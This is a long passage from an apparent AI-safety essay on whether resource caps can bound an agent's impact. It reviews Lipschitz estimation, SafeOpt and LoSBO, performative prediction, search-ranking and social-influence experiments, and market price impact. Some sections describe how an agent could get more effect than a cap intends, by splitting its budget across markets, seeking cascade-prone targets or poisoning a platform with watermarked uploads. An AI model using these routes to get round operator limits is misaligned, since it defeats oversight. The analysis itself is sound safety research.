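In *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023) derive lower limits on the number of samples needed to estimate the constant, with and without noise. They also propose a faster estimator that converges to the true constant under a wide range of noise conditions. But an operator has only limited data, and convergence alone doesn't bound the error of an estimate made from it.

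A probability bound in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) shows how the number of samples can grow. It limits the chance that n random samples fail to come within a tolerance δ of the constant to

3 × exp(−n × κ × δ^(2d−1))

where d is the number of input dimensions and κ is a constant that depends on d. With δ = 0.1, each extra dimension multiplies the required n by 100, apart from the change in κ. The result also relies on an assumption about the function, which the paper calls mild. By the spike argument, some such assumption must stop the steepest region from being arbitrarily narrow.

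#### The CLEVER score

An earlier dispute about image classifiers shows how a slope estimate can go wrong. In 2018, Weng and colleagues proposed CLEVER, a score that estimates how much someone must alter an image before a neural network classifies it differently. It measures the network's slope at random points near the image, then uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, to estimate the steepest slope there. This assumes that the sampled slopes indicate how steep the unsampled ones can be.

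*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a counterexample. If a network that is very sensitive to its input first rounds each input value to one of 255 levels per unit, its output becomes a staircase, flat almost everywhere. The slope is zero at nearly every random sample, so CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. To give the function a Lipschitz constant, as CLEVER requires, Goodfellow replaced the vertical jumps with narrow ramps. Narrower ramps are steeper, and a random sample is less likely to land on one. If ramps occupy a millionth of the range, their slope is a million times the average, and 1,000 random samples miss them all 99.9 per cent of the time.

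Goodfellow wrote that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that the method samples many points, so it is likely to get outside regions where the slope is misleading. It treated rounding separately because the usual way of computing slopes fails there. Goodfellow had already granted that CLEVER may give reasonable estimates if its user knows about such a staircase and can remove it. A user can inspect a network, and can certify a bound for some networks by calculation, but nobody knows where such staircases are in an unknown environment.

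### Linear systems need only a few measurements

Testing is far more powerful if we know that an environment is linear, so that effects add up. Suppose the state is a single number x that changes in steps:

next x = a × x + b × u

An engineer who doesn't know a or b starts from x = 0 and applies an input of 1. If x becomes 2, then b = 2. If x then falls to 1 with no further input, a = 0.5. These two measurements determine the response to every input. Each unit of input moves x by 2, and its effect then halves at every step, so an agent with a budget of B cannot move x more than 2B from the baseline.

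*Verifying dissipativity properties from noise-corrupted input-state data* (2020) extends this idea to systems with many state variables. With noise-free data, its method finds the gain over unlimited time from a short record by solving one standard optimisation problem. This gain compares the accumulated squares of input and output instead of their plain totals. The engineer must record the full state at every step and vary the inputs enough, since she could learn nothing about b from an input that stayed at zero. The system must also be controllable, meaning that some sequence of inputs can steer it to any state.

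Many linear systems may fit the same noisy data. *Provably robust verification of dissipativity properties from data* (2020) assumes a known limit on the noise and certifies properties that hold for every linear system that fits the data. In the example, if unknown disturbances can shift x by up to 0.1 at each step, b could be anything from 1.9 to 2.1, and the bound on impact rises from 2B to 2.1B.

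These guarantees apply only if the environment is linear, and tests with small inputs may not reveal that it isn't. The tangent example responds to small inputs almost like a linear system, so an engineer could easily mistake the difference for noise and approve a budget at which the impact has no limit.

### How SafeOpt chooses safe experiments

Testing a real environment may also do the damage itself if the environment amplifies strongly. An engineer tuning a robot's controller, for example, can't try settings at random, because a bad one may wreck the robot. Safe Bayesian optimisation addresses this problem. Bayesian optimisation looks for the best setting in few experiments by using the results so far to choose the next one. Each setting has an unknown score, and the safe version requires that no experiment score below a threshold h.

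SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is the best-known method. It works as follows:

1. The engineer supplies at least one setting that is known to be safe.
2. A statistical model called a Gaussian process gives each setting a predicted score and a margin of error, which is narrow near past experiments and wide far from them.
3. From the lowest plausible score at each safe setting, SafeOpt calculates how far away the score could first fall below h. If the score is at least 3, h is 0 and the score changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, every setting within 1.5 units is safe too.
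4. SafeOpt considers the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set. It tries the most uncertain of these, then returns to step 2.

Step 3 relies on a known Lipschitz constant. The margin of error in step 2 relies on a bound on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a family of functions that the model can represent. The method calculates this margin by multiplying the model's uncertainty by a factor β, which is the norm bound plus a term that allows for noise. Roughly, the norm increases as the score varies more widely and more sharply. A tall, narrow spike has a very large norm, so the bound rules out the spikes that tests can't find. If all the assumptions are right, every experiment is safe with a high probability that the engineer chooses in advance.

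### When the smoothness bound is wrong

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examined how SafeOpt behaves when its assumptions fail. Every implementation they knew of replaced the calculated β with a rule of thumb, often a fixed number such as 2, 3 or 4. This replacement invalidates the guarantee. They ran simulated searches on 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10, repeating each search 10,000 times. For the versions with a calculated β, they set the probability of safety at 99 per cent.

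| Method | Searches that never got started | Searches with an unsafe experiment | The same, for the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
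| LoSBO, their alternative | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately. With the norm bound of 2.5, more than 13 per cent of searches on the worst function were unsafe, even though the rate across all searches was below 1 per cent, which appears to meet the target. An engineer has only one real machine, and it may resemble the worst function.

A very high bound is safe but often useless, because SafeOpt then can't certify any new settings. Even the correct bound prevented 30 per cent of searches from starting. Engineers also can't tell what counts as high. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found no way to derive a numerical upper bound from realistic engineering knowledge. Calculations from data generally give lower bounds, as we would expect from the spike argument.

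Safe experiments may also give little warning of what lies just outside the safe region. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, give the example of a system that multiplies its state by a constant *a* at every step. After 100,000 steps, a disturbance of 1 shrinks to 0.00005 if *a* = 0.9999 but grows to about 22,000 if *a* = 1.0001. They expect the sharpest changes in the areas that are unsafe to visit.

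#### Relying on a Lipschitz constant alone

LoSBO, the remedy that Fiedler and colleagues propose, bases safety only on a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on measurement error. After an experiment with a measured score of y, another setting at distance d is safe if

y − E − L × d ≥ h

The proof is that the true score at the first setting is at least y − E and can fall by at most L × d over a distance d. If both limits are correct, safety is certain, not just probable. The Gaussian process now only chooses among settings that have passed this check, so a poor model may slow the search but can't make it unsafe. The proof also works with a Hölder condition or any other known limit on how fast the score can fall with distance.

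LoSBO did better than SafeOpt in these simulations, but Fiedler and colleagues gave it a correct Lipschitz constant. They computed the constant from the test functions on a fine grid and added 10 per cent. The results therefore show that LoSBO works when the constant is correct, but not that anyone can find the constant for an unknown machine. The researchers also reject estimating it during the search, because the experiments needed for the estimate would already have to be safe.

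They argue that engineers can at least interpret a limit on slope, whereas the RKHS norm has no obvious physical meaning. In a later summary for control engineers, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to judge whether the result is reliable. This may be reasonable for a familiar machine. But a simulation gives a valid L only if it is at least as sensitive as the real system, and a simulator can predict well without meeting that condition, as the AI weather models do.

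The same method could set an agent's resource cap. Doing nothing has zero impact by definition, so this baseline is the first safe setting. Suppose a greenhouse has a known Lipschitz constant of 0.5 degrees per kWh, and the operator will accept an impact of 10 degrees. A cap of 20 kWh is then safe before any testing. If a test shows that a plan using 20 kWh warms the air by 6 degrees, give or take 0.5, any plan that differs from it by at most 7 kWh is also acceptable. Testing can therefore justify a looser cap, but only if the operator already knows the constant.

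### Attempts to estimate the missing bound

Several later methods improve other parts of SafeOpt but keep the assumption that Fiedler and colleagues criticised. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) assumes a known norm bound for every agent. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) handles more kinds of noise but still takes the norm as known. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) acknowledges that a model's worst-case error cannot be estimated in general, and assumes a norm bound to make the estimate possible.

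Tokmak and colleagues instead estimate the norm from data, developing an approach from *PACSBO* (2024). Their program generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, calculates the norm of each and chooses one of the largest. If the true function's norm is drawn at random from the same distribution, it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being larger than all the others. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low for 2. The method also tuned the controller of a real pendulum in 30 rounds without an unsafe experiment.

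The crucial assumption is that the true function is a typical member of the same random family. Tokmak and colleagues concede that nobody has access to the distribution that real functions come from, so their random functions represent a prior belief about the unknown one. That belief may be sensible for a pendulum, but it would be a poor guide to an environment with locks and passwords, because people design those to respond to one input and ignore all others.

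Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) use a different assumption in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*. They fit the smoothest possible curve through the measurements, calculate its norm, and repeat this with more closely spaced measurements. The fitted curve's norm never exceeds the true norm but approaches it as the spacing shrinks. If the squared norm is 60, 80 and 90 at spacings of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the shortfall appears to halve each time, which suggests that the squared norm approaches 100 and the true norm is 10.

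This extrapolation is justified if the true function is somewhat smoother than the RKHS requires and the measurements are already dense enough to show the trend. A spike narrower than the spacing between measurements would not affect them. The method also needs noise-free data, and it must be safe to test anywhere. Those conditions can hold when engineers are building a fast approximation of a slow computer program, but not when a test might wreck a robot.

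*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a September 2026 review, still lists a known or estimated norm bound and the right choice of model among the conditions for safety. It adds that finding an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, which LoSBO needs instead, is "not trivial" in practice. It also says that the rules of thumb that invalidate the guarantees can still be useful, since they may make a search cautious. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that safe exploration generally requires prior knowledge, because nobody can certify any policy as safe without structural assumptions about how the unknown system behaves.

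## How strongly do people and online platforms amplify small inputs?

An AI agent that sends messages, posts reviews or ranks products acts on people, and nobody can derive their responses from known laws. People's reactions to a prediction may even change the predicted outcome. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* and state a Lipschitz condition for how strongly a population responds to them.

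### A Lipschitz constant for a population

A predictive model contains adjustable numbers, its parameters, which we can write together as θ. Once a firm starts using the model, people react to it. D(θ) is the resulting distribution of data, such as the incomes, debts and defaults of everyone who applies to the bank. The population is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × |θ − θ′|

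Here |θ − θ′| is the distance between the two sets of parameters, and W is the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, between the two distributions. *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (2022) describes W in terms of the best plan for transporting one distribution to the other. If we picture each distribution as a heap of earth with a total weight of 1, W is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the weight moved times the distance it travels. If a tenth of the applicants each open two extra credit cards and nobody else changes, W is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

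So ε is a Lipschitz constant, with the change in the model as the input and the shift in the population as the impact. But W is an average over everyone, so it can be small even when a few people are severely affected. For example, W would also be 0.2 if one applicant in a thousand opened 200 cards.

If a firm knew ε, it could calculate an upper bound on the loss (the penalty for errors) of a model it had never tried, much as LoSBO uses a known Lipschitz constant to certify untested settings. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the calculation. The firm works out the new model's average loss on the data it already has, then adds L × ε × d to allow for people's reactions. Here d is the distance between the old and new models, and L is an upper limit on how fast the loss changes with the data. If the average loss on the old data is 5, with L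 = 2, ε = 0.5 and d = 1, the average loss after people react is at most 6.

Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same distribution, whenever the firm deploys it. But earlier models also affect how real populations respond. Customers who leave because of a bad model may not come back when the firm restores the old one.

### When retraining settles down

Firms often retrain their models on fresh data. If those data reflect people's reactions to the previous model, the model and the population form a loop. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

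ε < γ/β

Both γ and β describe the loss function, which training tries to minimise. The slope of the loss must rise by at least γ for each unit of change in the parameters, and it must change by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data.

In outline, if two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the average loss on the two datasets differ by at most βεd at any point. Retraining moves each model to the point where its slope is zero. Because the slope rises by at least γ per unit of distance, those two points are at most βεd/γ apart. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the gap by at most εβ/γ. This factor is a loop gain, as in the small-gain theorem, with people contributing ε and the training procedure contributing β/γ.

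Suppose a festival publishes a forecast of its attendance. Without a forecast, 10,000 people would come, and every 1,000 people in the forecast attract another 500, so ε is 0.5. Each year the organisers forecast the attendance they saw the year before. (This minimises half the squared error, for which γ and β are both 1.) If their first forecast is zero, the next ones are 10,000, 15,000 and 17,500, and they approach 20,000. If every 1,000 people in the forecast attracted another 1,100 instead, those forecasts would be 10,000, 21,000 and 33,100, and would keep growing until the region had no more visitors to attract.

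Convergence doesn't mean that the impact is small. In the stable case, the forecast still doubles the festival's attendance.

Perdomo and colleagues give a simple case in which retraining never settles. Everyone's outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than ½, and 0 otherwise. A model trained on outcomes of 1 predicts 1, which makes all the outcomes 0. The next model predicts 0, which makes them all 1 again. No ε bounds the response here, because a tiny change in the prediction around ½ can change everyone's outcome.

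Retraining can also fail when people barely react. In another of their examples, the outcome is ε × θ, the parameter θ must lie between −1 and 1, and the loss is linear in θ, so γ is zero. Each retraining picks the end of the range opposite in sign to the last model. The model jumps between 1 and −1 however small ε is, and the amplification comes from the training procedure. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, repeats the warning that convergence is not guaranteed if the population's sensitivity or either property of the loss fails to meet its condition.

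### Has anyone measured ε?

Published estimates of ε for real populations are hard to find. Perdomo and colleagues started their simulations from real credit records but used a formula for the applicants' reactions. They chose the value of ε, and each simulated applicant changed features such as the number of open credit lines by ε times the weight the model gave them.

More recent work on the statistics of performative prediction has not measured the sensitivity, ε, either. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) draws its simulated data from a bell curve centred on ε × θ, so ε is known from the start. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) combines a few expensive survey responses with plentiful unlabelled data to put error margins on the model's parameters, not on ε.

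One obstacle is that cause and effect are hard to separate. Suppose a bank has always given the same score to applicants with the same history. No one can tell from its records whether applicants defaulted because of their finances or because of the interest rate that came with the score. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that randomised predictions can solve this problem, but records from a fixed, continuous prediction rule are not guaranteed to.

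They also describe a test on real data, from a system that warns schools across Wisconsin which students may drop out. If the warnings work, schools help those students stay, which makes the predictions false. Such a test can detect whether predictions change outcomes. But ε has to cover the response to every possible change in the model, so by the spike argument any finite set of trials gives only a lower limit on ε.

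There is still some reason to expect a population to respond smoothly, even though individual decisions are abrupt. Suppose the highest prices that 1,000 customers will pay are spread evenly between 0 and 10 dollars. Raising the price by a cent loses about one customer, whereas it could lose all 1,000 if they had the same limit. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that economic models in which everyone responds perfectly and in the same way produce sharp jumps that often don't match real behaviour. Adding random variation to people's responses leads to more robust conclusions. But this smoothing depends on people deciding separately, and on many platforms they can see what others have chosen.

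### Performative power

Another approach measures how far a firm can move its users. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, consider every change that a firm could make to its platform at a given moment. For each change f, they compare each user's data with what they would have been without it, and average the differences over all users. Performative power is the supremum of these averages:

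P = sup { average over users of the expected distance between z and z_f : f is a possible change }

Here z is a user's data without the change and z_f is the same user's data with it. P closely resembles the worst-case response ω(B), except that it covers the changes the firm could make instead of everything a budget allows. An investigator can measure the effect of a single change without understanding the market, but this gives only a lower limit on P.

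Hardt and colleagues also study a simple theoretical market. A monopoly has the most performative power, and it has more if it can treat each user differently. Two firms that offer interchangeable services have none, because users can switch. If real platforms behave similarly, a bound measured while users have alternatives could be too low after a competitor closes.

#### Moving a search result down one place

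In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The case depended partly on how much a result's position affects clicks. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this with a browser extension that rearranged the results before the user saw them.

For each search, the extension randomly showed either the original page or one of several altered versions. It could swap two of the top three results or hide advertisements and shopping boxes, but it never added anything. The setup took about 40 milliseconds, too short for users to notice. The 85 participants used the extension in their everyday browsing from September 2023 to January 2024 and produced 56,971 clicks. After the researchers removed unreliable data and each person's first four days, 45,625 clicks remained.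 Nearly 99 per cent were on Google.

The first result normally received 43 per cent of the clicks. When it swapped places with the second, its share fell to 24 per cent. The researchers also estimated the effect of adding advertisements or a shopping box to a page by comparing ordinary pages with versions that hid them.

| Change to the page | Share of its clicks that the first result loses |
|---|---|
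| Down one place | 44% |
| Down two places | More than 50% |
| Shopping box added* | 23% |
| Advertisements and box added* | 44% |
| Down one place, box added* | 53% |
| Down one place, advertisements and box added* | 66% |

*Only for searches that normally show a shopping box.

The starred figures are less certain because those searches made up only 3.2 per cent of the total. The participants were also not a random sample of the public; the researchers had contacted them personally or by email. But the European Commission had found an effect of similar size in Britain when a result moved down two places.

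Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use an illustrative calculation to estimate how these clicks affect a business. Suppose a rival shopping site gets 80 per cent of its search referrals from Google, and 70 per cent of those come while it is in one of the top two places. If moving it down and adding the other elements reduces its clicks by 53 per cent (four-fifths of 66 per cent, to be cautious), Google can influence about 30 per cent of its search referrals (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53).

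This amplification comes from the size of the audience, because one edit to a ranking changes the page for everyone who searches afterwards. Over a million searches that end in a click, the swap would take 190,000 clicks away from the first result. A cap on the number of edits can't limit the lost clicks unless the operator also knows how many people will see each edit. Per search, an edit can take at most the 43 per cent of clicks that the first result started with.

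The experiment assumes that rearranging the results of one search doesn't affect what people do in another. That is reasonable because people usually search alone, but it leaves out effects that pass from person to person.

### Following one small input

Most agents can't reorder Google's results, but they can vote, donate, sign petitions and post messages. Several teams have used actions like these to promote randomly chosen items and recorded what other people did next. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) explains that without random selection, runaway success might reflect luck, imitation or quality that only gradually becomes visible.

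#### One up-vote

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) voted at random on user comments on a social news site, thousands of them according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*. An artificial up-vote made later users 32 per cent more likely to give a positive rating and raised the final rating by an average of 25 per cent. At that average, one vote would add 2 points to a comment that would otherwise have scored 8.

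An artificial down-vote uses the same resource as an up-vote, one click, but it had no comparable effect because users corrected it. Amplification therefore depended on the direction of the vote. Muchnik and colleagues found that the increase from an up-vote also depended on the topic and on whether the person rating a comment was a friend or an enemy of its author. An operator who measured the amplification in one discussion could not assume that it would be the same in another.

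#### Songs in parallel worlds

Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, notes that seeing earlier ratings makes later ones path dependent, meaning early accidents affect the final result. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts examined this in an online music market by dividing listeners among several separate "worlds" that offered the same songs. In some worlds, listeners could see how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. In others, listeners chose without this information, and the researchers used a song's success there as a measure of its quality.

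Haldar, in *The difference between a herd and a crowd*, quotes the experimenters' conclusion that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Quality therefore limited how far social influence could move the best and worst songs, but the range for songs in between was so wide that a musician could learn very little from it. The differences between worlds came from listeners' own early choices, so the experiment shows how far outcomes can diverge but doesn't measure how many further downloads each artificial one would produce.

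#### Small gifts, awards and signatures

In *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics* (2014), van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues gave early successes to randomly chosen people and projects on four websites. Quartz's *To jumpstart your favorite cause help early* gives approximate sample sizes.

| Website | Sample | What the chosen half received |
|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter, which raises money for projects | Nearly 300 campaigns | 1 to 10 per cent of the funding goal |
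| Epinions, which published product reviews | Close to 500 reviews | Five-star ratings |
| Wikipedia | About 520 editors | A productivity award |
| Change.org, which hosts petitions | 200 petitions | 12 signatures |

In the first Kickstarter test, researchers donated to 100 of 200 new, unfunded projects. *Unique online experiments find success really does breed success* reports that 70 per cent of the projects they supported attracted later donations, compared with 39 per cent of the others. Giving twice as much money didn't bring twice as much success. Stony Brook University's *Study shows success breeds success* makes the stronger claim that greater initial success did not produce greater later success.

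Because the response levels off as gifts get larger, the smallest gifts have the highest gain. As in the "Bounded Harm" proof, an agent could increase its total effect by dividing its budget, for example by giving 1 dollar each to 200 projects instead of 2 dollars each to 100. But donors have limited money, so helping 200 projects at once might merely move donations from one project to another, and an experiment on a few projects can't show how much would move.

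The petitions responded much less. The 12 added signatures had no significant effect, although the sample may have been too small to reveal one. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues therefore repeated the test in *Success breeds success in collective political behavior*, using 400 petitions that differed only in carefully controlled ways and a wider range of initial signatures. Petitions that started with more signatures gained more later. The effect was significant but small, and the researchers concluded that displayed popularity may play only a minor role in collective action.

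#### A message that reaches friends

Robert Bond and colleagues found that a Facebook message encouraging people to vote increased turnout in the 2010 US congressional elections. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a repeat of the experiment during the 2012 presidential election. Voting again rose significantly, even though turnout messages usually have less effect in high-stakes elections, where people already hear from many other campaigns.

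Voting also rose among the close friends of people who received the message, and the total effect on friends was probably larger than the direct effect. If so, an operator who counted only the recipients would miss more than half of the impact. Each extra voter among the recipients would correspond to more than one among their friends, and if every further step multiplied the effect in the same way, it would grow like a loop with a gain above 1. But a friend of a friend may never see the message, and people have a limited number of friends who weren't already planning to vote.

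### The average response and the largest one

These experiments measure the average effect of ordinary inputs at one time and place, but a guarantee based on a resource cap depends on ω(B), the largest effect of any input the cap allows.

Averages can miss rare cases. Suppose 12 extra signatures do nothing for most petitions, but for one in 10,000 they lead to a million more. The true average gain is then 100 signatures per petition. A random sample of 400 petitions has a 96 per cent chance of including none of the rare ones, in which case researchers would measure no gain.

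The sensitive cases may also look almost identical to the others. In a model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978, each person joins a crowd once the number of people who have already joined reaches that person's threshold. Suppose 100 people are deciding whether to sign a petition, and their thresholds are 1 signature, 2 signatures, 3 signatures and so on up to 100. Without outside help, nobody signs. If one artificial signature is added, the first person signs, then the second, and so on until all 100 have signed. If the first person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, nobody signs after the artificial signature is added. The average threshold differs by only 0.01 between the two groups, but one artificial signature leads to 100 real ones in the first group and none in the second.

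An agent can search for such cases and try far more inputs than researchers do. *Can low-cost, scalable, online interventions increase youth informed political participation* reports an experiment with 7,521 young people in Morocco before the 2021 election, which tested three kinds of online help. One group got help with registering to vote, another watched a video about the value of voting, and a third used a tool that matched their views to the parties' positions. An agent allowed to send thousands of messages could test many versions, keep the most effective, and write a different one for each reader.

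Platforms that learn from their users' data can be especially sensitive to a chosen input. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a theorem about a group that adds a hidden signal, such as an invisible watermark, to everything it uploads, and gives all those items the same label. Let α be the group's share of the training data, and let ξ be the share of ordinary data that happens to contain the signal. If the platform learns the best possible predictor, then it gives the group's label to new items with the signal at a rate of at least

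1 − ξ × (1 − α)/α

If the group supplies one upload in a thousand and the signal occurs in one ordinary upload in a million, this rate is at least 99.9 per cent. The group succeeds because it supplies almost all the uploads that carry the signal. A thousand unremarkable uploads in a million would hardly affect the predictor, but if they share a watermark, they can control how it treats every later item with that watermark. The theorem covers only the platform's predictions, and their effect on people would depend on how the platform uses those predictions.

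The field experiments are still evidence against the idea that societies are generally fragile. If most small interventions set off cascades, researchers who gave small boosts to hundreds of randomly chosen projects and petitions would have seen some. Instead, extra signatures had a small effect, larger gifts added little, and users corrected unfair down-votes. The average effect also limits how common large effects can be. If added signatures never reduce later support and bring in 5 more signatures on average, at most one petition in 20 can gain 100 or more.

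That limit depends on the true average, which a small sample may underestimate. But people also vote, donate and sign petitions online every day, and most of those acts have little effect. This is a good reason to expect a small impact from an agent that sends ordinary messages to people it hasn't specially selected, but it is much weaker evidence about an agent that has worked out which petition needs only one more signature.

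## What do financial markets show about responses to small inputs?

The experiments with petitions and search results measured inputs and responses in different units, such as signatures and clicks. On a stock exchange we can express both in money, and the exchange records every order. A stock market is therefore a good place to look for an amplification bound, if observation can establish one for any environment full of people. An agent with a spending cap might well act there, too.

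### The square-root law

Only a few shares are usually on offer at the current price, so someone who wants a large number splits the order into many small purchases over minutes or days. Traders call the whole order a metaorder. On average, a metaorder to buy raises the price, and one to sell lowers it, by a fraction of about

I = Y × σ × √(Q/V)

Here Q is the number of shares in the metaorder, V is the total number traded in a day, σ is the daily volatility (roughly, how far the price moves in a typical day) and Y is a constant close to 1. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (Bouchaud, 2021) reports that studies since the early 1980s have found this pattern in shares, futures, options, currencies and Bitcoin, provided Q is a small fraction of V.

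Bouchaud helped develop a theory that the square root arises because few shares are for sale near the current price. Suppose owners would sell 1 share at one cent above the current price, 2 more at two cents above, and so on. To raise the price by 10 cents, a buyer must then buy 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 shares, and to raise it by 20 cents, 210 shares. Doubling the price rise takes almost four times as many shares, so the rise grows roughly as the square root of the order's size.

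Earlier measurements of the exponent ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 and mostly came from the records of a single fund or broker. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, instead used every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019, with codes that identify each trader's orders. They treated a trader's consecutive orders in the same direction on the same day as one metaorder and fitted the exponent separately for each stock. The average over 2,299 fits was 0.489 (standard error 0.0015). The same method gave 0.489 on simulated prices that followed an exact square root, where the true exponent is 0.5, so they corrected the average to 0.500. The exponents varied between stocks only slightly more than they did in the simulation, which suggests that the same law holds for every stock.

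The law resembles a Hölder condition with exponent ½, except that it describes an average response and not the largest one. It has no Lipschitz constant at zero, as we can see by taking Y = 1 and σ = 2 per cent:

| Order, as a share of daily volume | Average price change | Price change per 1% of daily volume |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 2% |
| 0.0001% | 0.002% | 20% |

Cutting an order a hundredfold raises the gain tenfold, but a cap on order size still limits the average response in one stock. To keep the average change at or below 0.1 per cent, the operator would cap the agent's orders at (0.1 ÷ 2)² = 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent of daily volume.

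#### Very small orders

Real markets may not follow the square-root law for very small orders. In *Crossover from Linear to Square-Root Market Impact*, Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues (2018) examined about 8 million metaorders in American shares. The square root fitted orders between about 0.1 and 10 per cent of daily volume, but below 0.1 per cent the response was roughly proportional to the order. If this holds for all smaller orders, the gain would level off below that size, and a Lipschitz constant would exist. With the figures in the table, the maximum gain would be a price change of about 0.63 per cent per 1 per cent of daily volume.

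Other findings conflict with this. In *The "double" square-root law* (2025), Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues found in Tokyo data that even the individual small orders within a metaorder move prices in proportion to the square root of their size, once the market has had enough time to digest them. In the model from *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015), the range in which the response is proportional depends on the time between auctions and disappears when trading is continuous.

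Measuring such small responses is also difficult because investors often buy the same stock at the same time. *Co-impact* (2018) reports that for orders below about 0.01 per cent of daily volume, the measured price change levels off above zero, partly because it includes the effect of other people's orders. Suppose an agent buys 0.01 per cent of the daily volume while others buy 0.99 per cent, and the square-root law applies to the combined order. The price rises by 0.2 per cent, compared with 0.199 per cent without the agent. The agent therefore adds 0.001 per cent, a twentieth of what the table gives for an order of this size on its own. The gain at zero thus depends on other people's orders.

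#### Spreading the budget

In the "Bounded Harm" proof, an agent could increase its total effect by dividing its budget among many small actions. Splitting an order for a single stock doesn't have this effect, because the average price change depends on the size of the whole order (the "metaorder") and hardly at all on the number of pieces or how long they take to trade.

An agent can increase its total effect by dividing its budget among different stocks. Suppose a hundred companies are each worth 10 billion dollars, and their shares trade equally heavily. If the agent spends its whole budget on 1 per cent of the daily volume in one of them, the price rises by 0.2 per cent and the company's value by 20 million dollars. If it buys 0.01 per cent of the daily volume in each of the hundred, each price rises by only 0.02 per cent, but the combined value rises by 200 million dollars. Spreading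 a budget over N similar markets multiplies the total effect by √N, so the operator must also limit the number of markets or set a cap for each one.

#### From an average to a guarantee

The evidence suggests that the square-root law reflects how prices respond to orders, even though traders often buy because they expect the price to rise. Bouchaud reports that his fund, Capital Fund Management, studied purely random trades in 2010 and 2011 and found that they had the same short-term effect on prices as its other trades. Maitrier and colleagues combined orders from unrelated traders into artificial metaorders and found that these followed the same law. An agent's trades would therefore move a company's share price even if the agent knew nothing about the company.

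To set a cap, an operator also needs the constant Y, which is less certain than the exponent. Bouchaud gives about 0.5 for American shares, and Sato and Kanazawa found an average of 0.84 in Tokyo. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, estimated 0.69 for Apple's shares, or 0.34 after correcting for bias. These studies may not all measure volatility in the same way. Sato and Kanazawa say it is still not known what determines the constant for each stock.

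Volatility and volume also change from day to day. If volatility doubles while volume halves, the same order moves the price 2.8 times as far. Sato and Kanazawa excluded days when the price moved enough to reach the exchange's daily limit or trigger a trading halt, because such moves usually follow major news. That is reasonable for measuring a typical response, but an agent could choose to trade on those days.

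### What a dollar does to the whole market

The response looks larger if we compare the money spent with the change in a company's total value. A company is typically worth about 200 times the value of its shares traded in a day, so an order to buy 1 per cent of daily volume costs 0.005 per cent of the company's value. Bouchaud calculates that such an order typically raises that value by 0.125 per cent, or 25 dollars for each dollar spent.

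Most of this rise fades. In Bouchaud's theory, the part that lasts is proportional to the order, so it does have a Lipschitz constant. The constant is about 5/√T dollars per dollar, where T is the number of trading days before investors revise what they think a share is worth. With T = 20, the lasting effect is about 1 dollar per dollar. But Bouchaud chose 20 days as a plausible figure, and 5 days would give 2.2 dollars.

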